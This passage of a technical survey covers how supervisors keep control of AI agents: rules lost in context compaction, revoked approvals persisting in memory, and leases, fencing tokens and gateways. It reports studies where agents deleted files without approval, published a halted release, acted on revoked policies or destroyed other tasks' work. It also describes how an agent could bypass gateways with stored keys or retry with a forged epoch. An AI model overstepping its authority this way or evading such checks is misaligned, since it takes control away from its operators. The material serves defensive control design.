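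*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the model never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction to get approval. When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the model still made unapproved deletions in 13 sessions.

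In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), seven models never broke a rule while it was visible but broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. The rate depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen deliberately used short summaries, which make violations more common. The rate rose from 7% to 28% as the limit fell from 300 words to 15.

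Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, controlled what the summary contained. Agents never exceeded their authority when the summary kept the limits, but did so in 87% of runs when the experimenters left the limits out and an unauthorized action was available. In one scenario, an operator has told the agent to stop a software release, and the agent commits a violation if it publishes anyway. The experiment did not measure how often ordinary summaries lose such limits.

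Estimates of how often summaries drop constraints differ widely. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept an average of only 17% of the constraints they had inserted. They used mostly small models and, in two of their three settings, long contexts stitched together from separate conversations. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries kept 81%. Those summaries dropped only 6% of the instructions about which features to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

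Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries tend to keep what the agent needs to continue. An agent can often recover a forgotten feature from its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. The losses also accumulate with repeated compaction. In one of their benchmarks, of three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

A harness can prevent much of this by storing rules outside the conversation and reinserting them after each compaction. Chen's version cut violations to zero using about 47 tokens, and a similar tool by Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of constraints. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads the system prompt and the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction, but rules for particular folders disappear until the agent next touches a matching file. Sub-agents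 keep running during compaction.

Reinserting the stored text after every compaction prevents a rule from being forgotten, but does not keep it current. If the owner has revoked an approval that is still in the stored text, the harness will keep reinserting it.

### Approvals that survive in memory

Many agents also have a long-term memory, where the harness looks up notes from earlier sessions that seem relevant. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a deployment and the new one did not.

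Two of the systems returned both policies, Graphiti by default and mem0 only after the researchers overrode a setting that withholds expired records. Both systems ranked the revoked policy higher in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The harness passed the agent the text of each policy without its date or status, so the agent could not tell which was in force. Shen and colleagues address this with a filter that withholds revoked records from the model.

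Sometimes an agent could find the newer record but has no reason to look. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent inherits one-line memories and can check only some of them against an archive. An outdated line looks exactly like a current one, and the agent sees the newer record only if it checks that line.

A later event can also undermine an old memory without directly contradicting it, and the benchmark *STALE* (2026) covers such cases. *TRACE* (2026) describes one in which a user tells an agent that they are always asleep by 10:30 p.m. While that agent is away, the user tells another agent about a new evening job that gets them home after midnight. When the first agent returns, the user asks whether to accept a rent reduction in exchange for locking a gate at 10:15 every night. The user never withdrew the statement about bedtime, so a system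 that looks only for explicit revocations would treat it as current.

An agent's memory can widen an approval as well as preserve it. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to "just do it" when it asks before deleting a file from the user's own development machine. The agent saves a note that this user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". The note turns approval to skip confirmation for one small deletion into standing permission, and the user may not know it exists.

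Deleting the original note is not enough to withdraw such a permission. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that summaries, copies and cached plans derived from a record can keep influencing the agent after the record is gone, and that each needs its own check. The survey infers this from research on memory and does not measure it, but the lost and revived instructions described above are consistent with it.

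## Leases: authority that expires unless renewed

Stop commands and notices work only if something at the agent's end receives the message and acts on it. That won't happen if the agent has crashed or disconnected, so the supervisor needs a way to take the task back without hearing from the agent. A lease makes this possible because the agent learns in advance when its claim will end. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for file servers.

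### From grant to reassignment

In their system, workstations keep local copies of files that belong to a central server.

1. A workstation fetches a file, and the server grants it a lease of, say, 10 seconds. During that time the server will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can reuse its copy without checking.
2. If the workstation needs the file again after the lease ends, it asks for an extension. The server sends a new version if the file has changed.
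3. If the workstation doesn't ask, the lease lapses and the workstation may no longer use its copy. Neither side has to send anything.
4. When someone wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval, and each holder that approves discards its copy. If a holder doesn't answer, the server waits for that holder's lease to end and then makes the change.

When an agent goes silent, the supervisor waits for its lease to end and then gives the task to another agent, so a crash delays the work by at most one lease term. If the supervisor itself crashes, it must still honour the leases it has granted. In Gray and Cheriton's simplest solution, the server stores only the length of the longest lease it has granted and, after restarting, delays every change for that long.

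The file server both grants the leases and stores the files, so every write passes through it. Many supervisors lack this advantage. For example, a supervisor may grant a lease on a deployment task while a separate service performs the deployment. If that service has no record of the lease, only the agent can enforce it, by sending no requests after the lease ends.

### When the holder has to stop

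The holder must stop before the supervisor treats the task as free, but the two don't start counting at the same moment. The supervisor counts from the grant and the holder from the grant's arrival. In between, one machine has to send the message, the network has to carry it and the other machine has to receive it. The two clocks may also run at different speeds. Gray and Cheriton therefore give the holder a shorter term:

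holder's term = max(0, granted term − (travel time + 2 × processing time) − clock allowance)

Suppose a supervisor grants agent A a 60-second lease. The grant takes 0.2 seconds to travel and 0.1 seconds to process at each end, so A receives it 0.4 seconds after the lease starts. The engineers allow another 0.6 seconds for clock error, which leaves A 60 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 59 seconds from the grant's arrival. A therefore stops at 59.4 seconds, 0.6 seconds before the supervisor may reassign the task.

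If A's clock runs 1% slow, 59.6 seconds pass while A counts 59, and A stops just before 60 s. If it runs 5% slow, A doesn't stop until 62.1 s, when another agent may already own the task. A fast supervisor clock is also dangerous, because the supervisor may reassign the task before A stops. A fast clock on A or a slow one on the supervisor only makes A give up earlier than necessary. The clocks don't have to show the same time, as long as the grant states a duration and the engineers know how far the clocks can drift.

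The formula also depends on an estimate of the message delay, which can be badly wrong. Kleppmann describes a client that requests a lock and then pauses while the reply is in transit. The lock expires and another client takes it. The first client then resumes, reads the old reply and treats the lock as its own. A holder can guard against this by counting the lease from the moment it sent its request, since the lease can't have started before then. This loses a little time on each lease but removes the need to estimate the delay.

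An agent must also allow for the time its request takes to reach the deployment service. If the request could take two seconds to arrive, A has to send it by 57.4 s.

### Why the suspended agent still gets through

The shorter term doesn't stop agent A's late request, because the host can still suspend A between checking its lease and sending.

The formula could also subtract the longest possible pause, but only if someone could guarantee a limit on pauses. If that limit were 90 seconds, a 60-second lease would give a result below zero, so A could never safely send anything. A 180-second lease would leave A 89 seconds to send. Nobody can guarantee such a limit for a laptop whose owner may close the lid for the weekend. Kleppmann notes that firm limits on pauses exist mainly in systems such as car airbags.

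The check is still worth making because an agent spends most of its time waiting for a model or a tool. A pause will usually fall during that wait, and the agent will find that its lease has lapsed when it checks after waking. It will send a request under a lapsed lease only if it pauses between the check and the send. This should be rare for any one request, but a large fleet sends many requests. To prevent these cases, the deployment service itself has to refuse requests that carry an old epoch.

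### How long a lease should last

Gray and Cheriton found that leases of about 10 seconds were long enough for file access. These leases cut the checking traffic to a tenth of what checking every time required, and brought the server's total load within 5% of the load with leases that never expired. Longer leases saved little more and made everyone wait longer after a crash.

That result depends on reads that take almost no time, but a single model call can outlast a 10-second lease. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026), a preprint on agents that share documents, describes a system in which an agent can lose its lock this way. When an agent takes an exclusive lock to edit a document, a central service starts a timer, set to 30 seconds by default. If the agent hasn't submitted its edit when the timer runs out, the service assumes the agent has crashed, restores the last saved version and releases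 the lock.

When he ran benchmarks on throttled cloud machines, some model responses took more than 20 seconds. The timer fired while the model was still writing, and the service discarded a valid edit. He saw this consistently on those machines but gives no counts. He also has no formula for setting the timer, because that would require knowing how response times are distributed. Even a 20-second response leaves only 10 seconds for everything else the agent does while it holds the lock.

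A longer timer would save more edits but slow recovery from crashes. Renewal avoids much of this trade-off, but agents cannot extend the timer in the protocol Parakhin describes. If the harness could renew the lease in the background, a 60-second lease would be enough for a model call of any length. Renewing every 15 seconds would give the harness three attempts before expiry, so it would keep the lease even if network trouble caused two of them to fail.

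The agent can also draft its edit without the lock and take the lock only to save it. The lease can then be short, but if another agent changes the document during drafting, the draft may need reworking.

### What a renewal proves

A renewal shows that some code on the agent's machine was running a moment ago and could reach the supervisor. If a background timer in the harness sends the renewals, often called heartbeats, they don't show what the model is doing. They continue even while the model repeats a failing command or waits for a tool that will never return.

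Gray and Cheriton describe a version of this problem. In their basic design, a workstation extends its lease on a file only when it reads the file again, so an extension shows that it is still using the file. Extending leases in advance makes reads faster, but then an idle workstation keeps renewing its leases, and anyone who wants to change the leased files has to get its approval.

A harness could likewise renew only after the agent completes a step, such as a tool call, a commit or a test run. The two methods fail in different situations:

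| Situation | Heartbeat from the harness | Renewal after each completed step |
|---|---|---|
| The machine crashes | The lease lapses | The lease lapses |
| One model call takes ten minutes | The agent keeps the task | The agent loses the task if the lease is shorter than that |
| A tool never returns | The agent keeps the task indefinitely | The lease lapses |
| The model repeats a failing command | The agent keeps the task | The agent keeps the task, unless something judges whether the steps are useful |

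A supervisor can use heartbeats with a short lease to detect crashes, and set a separate, longer limit on the time since the last completed step. Neither check detects an agent that keeps completing steps without making progress, so someone has to look at the work to catch that.

### Counting actions instead of seconds

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, July 2026 preprint) defines a lease that counts actions, so a slow model call can't use it up. The lease names a goal, a phase of the task, the resources and types of effect that the agent may use, and a budget of protected actions. A monitor outside the agent's control counts each protected action that it admits. The lease remains fresh until someone revokes or suspends it or the agent uses up the budget.

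Such a budget wouldn't have stopped agent A. If A's lease had allowed one deployment and set no deadline, A would still have had that deployment available at 110 s. If the supervisor had revoked the lease at 65 s, the monitor would have refused the request with or without a budget. A crashed agent never uses up its budget, so the supervisor needs a deadline or a revocation to get the task back.

A budget limits how much an agent can do on stale authority, while a deadline limits how long everyone else has to wait. Zhang and Zhang note that a lease can carry both. Their paper presents a formal model and reports no measurements. Parakhin applies the same idea to information, with an option that makes an agent fetch a document again after reading its stored copy a set number of times.

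### Taking work back before the lease ends

A supervisor may want to move a task while the agent holding it is healthy and still renewing its lease. Suppose an agent's 60-second lease on the deployment began at 0 s, and at 30 s the supervisor decides to take the deployment away from it.

The server can refuse further renewals and wait for the lease to expire at 60 s. Gray and Cheriton suggest this for system files that many workstations share. The server periodically broadcasts one lease extension to all the workstations, and to change a file, it omits that file's lease from the next broadcast. It doesn't have to contact any holder, but safety still depends on the lease's timing assumptions.

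It can instead ask the agent to give up the task, and wait for the lease to expire if no answer comes. For files, approval takes milliseconds, but an agent's harness should answer only after it has blocked new tool calls and dealt with those already under way. Only confirming receipt would be no better than the cancel acknowledgements described earlier. While a change is waiting, Gray and Cheriton's server also grants no new leases on the file, so a stream of new holders can't postpone the change forever.

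The supervisor can also raise the epoch and reassign the task at once, but only if every sink refuses requests with the old epoch.

Taking work away without any of these precautions makes the lease meaningless. In the Xerox Distributed File System, each lock had a minimum time before the system could break it. Clients ignored that time, and the system didn't reliably tell them when it broke a lock, so Gray and Cheriton class these locks as leases of zero length. The Andrew file system relied on notices instead of expiry. If a notice couldn't get through, the server changed the file anyway, and the workstation could keep using its old copy until it next contacted the server, at most ten minutes later.

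### Who may displace a healthy holder

An agent with broad system privileges can also displace another agent's work without a decision from the supervisor, for example by killing a process that occupies the network port it needs. The operating system allows this because it checks only whether the agent may kill processes.

*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026 preprint) puts a program called a broker between the agent's choice of action and its execution. Each protected file, port, lock, process or share of capacity has a lease that records which task holds it, for whom, until when, and how to test whether the holder is healthy. The broker identifies the resource an action would actually touch, looks up the lease, tests the holder's health and estimates how the action would affect the holder. It can then allow the action, limit it, suggest an alternative or tell the agent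 to wait. Destroying a healthy holder's work requires a single-use override that names the task, the operation and the resource.

The researchers wrote 60 scenarios in which a new task needs something that a healthy older task is using. Two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Granite 3.3 2B, chose actions from a fixed list under five controls. The table combines the results from both models, giving 120 runs for each control.

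| Control | Older task harmed | New task completed | New task completed, older task unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 118 | 13 |
| Prompt asking the model to preserve existing work | 88 | 114 | 26 |
| Fixed list of forbidden operations | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Lock that admits one action at a time | 105 | 118 | 13 |
| LeaseGuard | 0 | 110 | 110 |

The one-at-a-time lock made no difference because it controlled the order of actions but still admitted every destructive one. LeaseGuard's count of zero mostly confirms that the code works as designed, since the broker exists to refuse such actions. The more informative result is that new tasks still succeeded in 110 runs. In 81 runs the model chose again from the broker's alternatives, and it completed the task in 73 of them. The broker's decisions took a fraction of a millisecond, but each second choice required another model call.

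The study doesn't test whether a larger model would follow the preservation prompt more reliably. The protection covers only actions that pass through the broker, so an agent with direct access to a privileged shell could bypass it. An early version had a more basic flaw that let an agent displace a holder by claiming the holder's task number. The later version also checks whom the agent is acting for.

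LeaseGuard still lets another task destroy a healthy holder's work if the holder misses a renewal and its lease lapses. Zhu and colleagues suggest more reliable renewal, or a grace period that includes a health check. A health check would protect an agent that is running normally but lost a few renewal messages. It would add little in agent A's case, because a suspended machine wouldn't answer the check.

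### Locks in fleets of coding agents

Cursor, which makes coding tools, had trouble with locks when it ran many agents on one software project. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents at first coordinated through a shared file, where each claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was meant to prevent two agents from claiming the same task. Willison wrote in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* on 23 January 2026 that Cursor had published this account the week before.

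Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or failed while holding it. Some tried to take a lock they already had, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that more prompting didn't help, and that the agents rarely used a tool for waiting on one another's work.

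Expiring locks would have handled agents that crashed or failed to release them, but not agents that ignored the lock. Several of these mistakes were possible only because the models operated the lock themselves. A harness that takes, renews and releases leases in ordinary code would prevent those mistakes, although it wouldn't shorten the queue.

Cursor next let agents read freely and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks, which Lin attributes to the lack of hierarchy. In the final design, planning agents create tasks, and each worker takes one, works on its own copy of the code and submits the finished result. Hundreds of workers ran this way with few conflicts, and the team accepted those that occurred. This is Cursor's own account of its product research, and it includes no controlled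 comparison of the designs.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) explains why locks suit agents badly. Under two-phase locking, a standard database method, a program locks everything it reads or writes and keeps those locks until it finishes. A database transaction takes milliseconds, but an agent may think for minutes while others wait. Agents also read widely, often searching an entire code repository, so they lock far more than they need. This easily leads to deadlock, where each agent waits for something another has locked. A database would break the deadlock by undoing one program's work, but an agent's changes may already have taken effect in an outside system.

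On ten workloads with conflicting tasks, two-phase locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one at a time. The main alternative, which checks for conflicts at the end and restarts an agent that has one, was 0.93 times as fast as running them one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Without coordination, only 13% of trials passed.

CoAgent lets agents keep working and notifies them when another agent changes something they have read. The model judges whether the change matters and repairs only the affected steps, while the framework reverses any writes that happened in the wrong order. CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time, with correctness within 5% of that baseline. It depends on the model's judgement, which was wrong in 5% of trials with an inexpensive model.

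The objection is to locking shared data for the length of a task. A lease on a task blocks only agents that would otherwise do the same job, and Cursor's final design still gives each task to one worker. But task leases can't prevent every conflict between agents. In one of Lyu and colleagues' measured runs, one agent listed the services running a faulty software version and began replacing it across a cluster. Before the repair reached one of those services, a second agent set up a trial copy of it with the faulty version. The copy wasn't on the first agent's list, so it stayed in the cluster, and both agents reported success. Each agent had its own task and changed only its own objects, so exclusive ownership of tasks or objects would not have helped.

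## Fencing: refusing requests from an earlier owner

A lease protects a task only if the old agent stops in time, which a suspended agent can't do. Fencing moves the check to the sink. The supervisor numbers each assignment, the agent includes that number in every request, and the sink refuses any request whose number is out of date. Whenever agent A wakes and sends its old deploy request, the deployment service refuses it, even though A still has no record of losing the task.

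### The algorithm

For each task, the supervisor keeps an epoch and the sink keeps a rejection floor, which is the lowest epoch the sink will still accept.

1. When the supervisor assigns the task, it adds one to the epoch, saves the new value and gives it to the new owner.
2. The owner's harness attaches the task's name and the epoch to every request.
3. The sink compares the request's epoch with its floor and refuses the request if the epoch is lower.
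4. Otherwise the sink carries out the request. If the epoch is above the floor, the sink raises the floor to match.

For a request with epoch *e* and a floor *F*, the rule is:

accept only if e ≥ F, then set F = max(F, e)

The sink has to compare and write in one atomic step, so that nothing can raise the floor in between. Suppose one part of the service checks A's request against a floor of 7 and then pauses. Another part raises the floor to 8 for agent B, and the first part then resumes and carries out A's request. The service has acted on an outdated check, just as A did. A database can avoid this by storing the floor next to the data, and checking the floor and writing the data in one transaction. A deployment takes minutes and involves many machines, so a deployment service can make only the decision to start it atomic.

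The floor also has to survive a restart. A service that forgot its floor in a crash would accept epoch 7 again.

Fencing doesn't need clocks, because the sink only compares two numbers. The result is the same whether A was paused for ten seconds or ten days, so a badly chosen timeout wastes work but doesn't let two owners write.

Not every task needs fencing. Kleppmann separates locks that save effort from locks that protect correctness. An approximate lock is good enough if its failure means paying for a few extra model calls because two agents summarised the same document, but not if it could let two agents deploy to the same servers.

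The epoch check also accepts duplicate requests from the current owner, because an owner sends many requests under one epoch. The sink needs an idempotency key to recognise the duplicates.

### Sequencers in Chubby

Google used this method in Chubby, a service that lets programs agree on which machine is in charge of a job, usually for hours or days. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes the same danger of a request arriving after another process has taken the lock.

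His simplest fix takes very little code. The process that holds the lock sends the lock's acquisition count with each write, and one new if-statement on the file server rejects any write whose count is lower than the current one.

Chubby's general version is the sequencer, a short string that the lock holder can request and pass on to other servers. It contains the lock's name, its mode (exclusive or shared), and a generation number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. The name is needed because one server may handle many locks, and generation numbers can only be compared within the same lock.

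A server can check a sequencer against its cached copy of Chubby's records. A server that doesn't keep a connection to Chubby open can instead compare the sequencer with the most recent one it has seen.

Chubby doesn't force any server to run the test. Its locks are advisory, so a program without the lock can still change the file. Burrows explains that the locks often protect resources that belong to other services, and that real enforcement would have required extensive changes to those services.

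For servers that can't check sequencers, Chubby offers a lock-delay. If a lock becomes free because its holder failed or became unreachable, nobody else can take it for a period the holder chose in advance, up to one minute. In the running example, a one-minute delay after the lease lapsed at 60 s would have kept B from starting until 120 s, so A's request at 110 s would have arrived while nobody else was working. But if A had slept 15 seconds longer, its request would have arrived after B could start, and the delay wouldn't have helped. Even at 110 s, the service would have deployed on instructions that the supervisor wanted to replace. Burrows calls the lock-delay imperfect but offers it because important protocols change slowly.

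### The argument over Redlock

In a 2016 essay criticizing Redlock, Kleppmann calls the epoch a "fencing token". Redlock is an algorithm in which a client takes a lock by getting it from a majority of several independent Redis servers, typically five. In Kleppmann's example, client 1 gets token 33 and pauses until its lease expires. Client 2 then gets token 34 and writes to a storage server. When client 1 wakes and sends its write with token 33, the server rejects it because it has already processed token 34.

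Redlock can't supply fencing tokens because it marks each lock with a random value, and random values have no order. Kleppmann advised anyone who needs correctness to use a consensus system such as ZooKeeper, whose internal version numbers always rise, and to check tokens on every access to the protected resource.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock and writes as antirez (2016), replied the next day. He mainly objected that people need a lock most when they have no other control over the resource. If a store can refuse late writes, he argued, it can already sort out conflicts, so it's unclear why anyone would add a strong lock. Many locks protect things that can't do this, such as an outside company's interface or a physical object that a machine moves.

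He also argued that Redlock's random value could serve the same purpose as the token. A client writes its value into the resource when it starts work, and later saves its changes only if that value is still there.

Sanfilippo answered Kleppmann's example of a client that pauses while the replies granting its lock are in transit. Redlock reads the clock before and after it collects the replies, and discards the lock if too much time has passed. He argued that only a pause after the second reading can cause harm, and that this problem affects every lock that expires. He did concede that Redis should use a clock that can't jump.

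He seems to be right about the delayed replies. His random-value scheme also prevents the outcome that worried Kleppmann most, in which one client unknowingly overwrites another's changes. But it doesn't ensure that the current owner's changes are the ones saved, because a client can tell from a random value that something changed, but not which of two owners is newer. Suppose the host suspends A before A has written its value into the resource. B writes its own value at 65 s and begins work. A resumes at 110 s, replaces B's value with its own and saves its changes. The data stays intact, but B's save then fails even though B now owns the task.

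Ordered tokens are useful for preemption because the supervisor needs the newer owner to take precedence, however late the older one returns. Sanfilippo wrote that he found it hard to think of a use for such tokens.

His main objection matters more for agents than it did for databases, because agents spend much of their time calling services that other people run. A typical mail provider has no field for an epoch, so someone has to build the check in front of such a service or do without it.

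Kleppmann added a note to his essay saying that Sanfilippo had made some good points but that he stood by his own conclusions. Neither man disputed that a pause after acquisition can defeat any lock that expires. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a retrospective on Sanfilippo's web domain, says both sides agree that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees where the resource supports them. This goes further than his 2016 reply, which called the token solution unrealistic. The exchange did not settle how often resources support them.

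### The gap before the new owner's first write

In Kleppmann's example, client 2 writes before client 1 wakes, but in the running example A wakes 20 seconds before B's first write. If the deployment service gets epochs only from incoming requests, it has not received epoch 8 by 110 s. It therefore compares A's epoch 7 with a floor of 7 or lower, and deploys.

| Time | Event | Floor rises only with writes | Supervisor raises the floor first |
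|---|---|---|---|
| 65 s | The task passes to B with epoch 8 | Floor stays at 7 or lower | Floor becomes 8 |
| 110 s | A's request arrives with epoch 7 | Accepted | Refused |
| 130 s | B's first write arrives with epoch 8 | Accepted, and floor becomes 8 | Accepted |

The gap may do little harm when B will overwrite a file completely, but it defeats the purpose of the fence for a deployment or a payment. The gap also tends to be longer with agents than with ordinary programs, because an agent may read and plan for many minutes before it changes anything.

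The remedy is to raise the floor at the sink before the new owner starts:

1. The supervisor saves epoch 8 as the task's new epoch.
2. It tells the deployment service to refuse anything below 8 for this task.
3. The service saves the new floor and confirms it.
4. Only then does the supervisor give the task to B.

The floor never falls, so repeating the second step does no harm, and the supervisor can resend the order if the confirmation goes missing. If the supervisor crashes before the last step, nobody can write until it recovers, which delays the work but is safe. The drawback is that the supervisor can't safely start B while the deployment service is unreachable.

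Chubby follows the same order when one of its own main servers replaces another. According to Burrows, the new server first picks a new epoch number and rejects calls that carry an older one, and it starts handling its clients' ordinary requests only later.

A sink can also look up the current epoch each time a request arrives, as a server does when it checks a sequencer against its cached Chubby records. Chubby completes a change to those records only after every client has discarded its cached copy or lost the right to use it, so the server doesn't have to wait for B's first write to learn that the epoch has changed. However, the sink then depends on another service for each check and must refuse requests when it can't get a reliable answer.

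Raising the floor can't undo requests the service has already accepted. If A's request had arrived at 64 s, the service would have been right to accept it, and B would have to find out what A had done. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that tracks what agents may spend. The system uses an epoch to refuse requests from earlier owners, but never as evidence that an earlier effect didn't happen.

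### When work returns to an earlier worker

If the sink just stores the current owner's name and refuses everyone else, fencing fails when work passes from A to B and back to A, a pattern that programmers call the ABA problem.

Suppose B fails at 140 s and the supervisor gives the deployment back to A's machine, where a new run starts under epoch 9. A request from A's first run, delayed in the network, then reaches the service. If the service compared only names, it would accept the request, because the sender and the current owner are both named A. The service refuses the request if it compares epochs, because the request carries epoch 7, which is lower than 9.

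*DHSched*, a September preprint (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measured this failure in a service for digital avatars. Each session turns a stream of text into speech and video on a worker machine with a graphics processor. The service moves sessions between workers when a machine fails, becomes overloaded or needs maintenance, and the old worker may keep running after the move. If both workers receive the text, they both generate speech and video from it.

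DHSched identifies each assignment by the worker's name together with an epoch. A controller sits between the text and the workers, and releases each piece of text only to the worker that holds the current assignment. The researchers simulated 100,000 random sequences of reassignments, delays and repeated messages under each of several rules:

| What the system checks | Runs in which more than one assignment received text |
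|---|---|
| Nothing after the assignment | 99.9% |
| The assignment, once, when the worker first connects | 99.4% |
| The worker's name, at every release | 14.0% |
| The worker's name and epoch, at every release | 0% |

The simulation returned the work to the earlier worker with a probability of 55%. The name check failed in 25.5% of those runs, or about 14% of all runs, so the ABA pattern seems to account for all of the name check's failures. The team also ran 10,000 ABA sequences against a real Redis store. The name check let old requests through in 20.2% of them, and the check with epochs in none.

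These percentages depend on the delays the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how often a real service would fail. Wang and colleagues also report that their production system moved 9,927 sessions on one day in June 2026 with no observed case of two owners. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison without the check.

The supervisor's orders can be out of date too. DHSched's recovery jobs find a new worker for a session after a failure, but a delayed job may run after another job has already moved the session. Each job therefore carries the epoch that was current when the system created it, and the system discards the job if the epoch has since risen. Without this rule, old jobs restored an outdated owner in 6.8% of simulated runs when each job had a 10% chance of delay, and in 34.9% when the chance was 50%.

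DHSched checks a worker's input, and its guarantee covers only future input. This suits an avatar, which has nothing new to perform without new text. The equivalent for agent A would be to withhold further model responses from it, but that would not stop A's deploy request, which was complete before the host suspended A. An agent's outgoing requests therefore need to be checked before they take effect.

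### Ownership epochs in coding-agent systems

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* applies the algorithm to teams of coding agents. Jarmak's paused worker, described earlier, loses work item W-311 to worker B, and only an epoch check can stop the paused worker's late change. The check belongs wherever a change takes effect, such as the head of a Git branch, the record of finished work, or the program that calls outside services.

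Jarmak rejects checking when the scheduler dispatches the work. Such a check would rely on the scheduler's record of which workers are active, which is wrong in the cases the check is meant to catch. Agent A would have passed it at any time before 60 s. DHSched's results support Jarmak's position, since checking the assignment once, at connection, prevented almost none of the simulated failures.

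In W-311, B's change still has to pass the normal tests and reviews, even though it carries the current epoch. Jarmak also wants teams to test the supervisor by feeding it outdated information, such as a completion report from a worker that has already lost the task. This is design guidance, and the book contains no measurements of how well fencing works.

Claim Plane, a prototype that coordinates coding agents in one repository, combines three protections. Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, a July preprint, sets them out for a single worktree, which is a working copy of a Git repository:

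- A lease allows one active writer at a time.
- An operating-system lock stops two copies of the control program on the same machine from managing the same worktree. Each copy could have its own database, and neither database would show the other's lease.
- A fencing token rises with every new writer lease. Agents change files through a trusted program called a broker, and a broker with an old token fails the check even if it is still running.

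Nikolaev tested the Claim Plane prototype on six pairs of programming tasks, with two agents on each pair. Two pairs passed when the agents ran in parallel without coordination, and four passed when the agents always worked one after the other. With Claim Plane, all six pairs passed in strict mode, which reserved every file region an agent might need. Three passed in flexible mode, which reserved some regions only when an agent first tried to change them.

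The strict mode also ended up running every pair sequentially, so its lead of two pairs over plain sequential work could be chance. Nikolaev presents the numbers only as a sign that the mechanisms work on live agents. None of the four arrangements measures fencing, because none tests what happens when a paused writer returns with an old token.

### Gateways for services that cannot check

Most outside services won't add an epoch check for someone else's agents. The operator can put a gateway in front of them, a program that forwards each request only if its epoch is current. Zhu and Wang's gateway also checks an identifier for the operation and provides an authoritative record of the outcome. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, a September 2026 preprint on tool calls that go out of date before they run, puts its last check immediately before the code that executes the tool. For tool calls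 with outside effects, the check can sit in a small program beside the service or in the service itself.

A gateway works only if every request to the service passes through it, a property called complete mediation. The usual method is to keep the service's credentials in the gateway and give the agent none. This is hard to enforce for a coding agent, which often has a command line, a network connection and many saved keys in its home directory. If A can find a deployment key on its own disk, it can call the service without going through the gateway.

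Nikolaev's safety argument does not cover actions that bypass the broker, though his system can detect some of them afterwards. Before each change, the broker compares the repository's contents with those left by its last recorded change, and it refuses to continue if they differ. This catches an agent that edited a file directly, but not one that sent an e-mail outside the broker, because the e-mail would leave no trace in the repository.

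A gateway also reintroduces a short delay between the check and the effect. Suppose it approves and forwards A's request at 64 s, but the network delays the request until 90 s. The supervisor raises the gateway's floor at 65 s, yet the outside service still carries out the request at 90 s. Before confirming a new floor, the gateway should therefore wait for the requests it has already forwarded to finish, or report them to the supervisor as unresolved. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* describes a comparable rule. If the outcome of a call is uncertain, the system saves a marker that survives a crash of the coordinating program and blocks any repeat or substitute call until a signed resolution arrives or the service moves to a newer generation.

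The harness should attach the epoch in ordinary code, where the model can't change it. A refusal might include the request's epoch, 7, and the current one, 8. A conventional program would stop with an error, but a language model that can edit the request might try again with 8. The gateway can prevent this by accepting only epochs that the supervisor has signed for a particular run. Zhu and Wang's gateway checks a signed permit tied to the epoch and the exact effect, so changing the epoch would invalidate the permit.

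### Tasks that touch several services

A deployment task may change a database, start a release and send an announcement. The supervisor can use epoch 8 for all three services, but each service keeps its own floor and must confirm the new one separately. If the database and the release service confirm while the mail gateway is offline, A can no longer change the database but might still send the announcement when the gateway returns. The supervisor must either keep B waiting or let B start with only the tasks whose services have confirmed.

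Fencing can also leave an operation half finished. Suppose A's database migration arrives just before the floor rises and its deploy request arrives just after. The database accepts the migration, but the release service refuses the deploy. Both services have applied the rule correctly, yet the old version of the product now runs on the new database layout. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) calls for settling conflicting changes at the shared point of execution, and also warns that an operation across several systems may complete only in part.

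### What a current epoch does not show

Services usually apply the check only to writes, so a superseded agent can keep reading. A service could also require a current epoch for reads, but that wouldn't remove data the agent has already read. If A copied customer records into its context at 15 s, it still has them at 110 s and can disclose them through any channel that lacks a check, such as a web search whose query contains a customer's name.

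Fencing also doesn't stop the old agent from wasting compute. A can plan, write code and run tests for hours before it sends anything that a sink will refuse. The refusal is often the first sign that A has lost the task, so the harness should end the run when it gets one. In DHSched, a failed check stops the old worker's input and starts its shutdown. If the harness instead reports the refusal to the model as an ordinary tool error, the model may try to finish the job another way.

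The epoch also doesn't track instructions, which can change while the owner stays the same. If the supervisor tells A at 30 s to deploy version 2.1 instead of 2.0 while A's machine is asleep, A will wake with epoch 7, which is still current, and deploy 2.0. The agent in Santos-Grueiro's example of the withdrawn approval also still owned its task, so a fence would have allowed the deployment.

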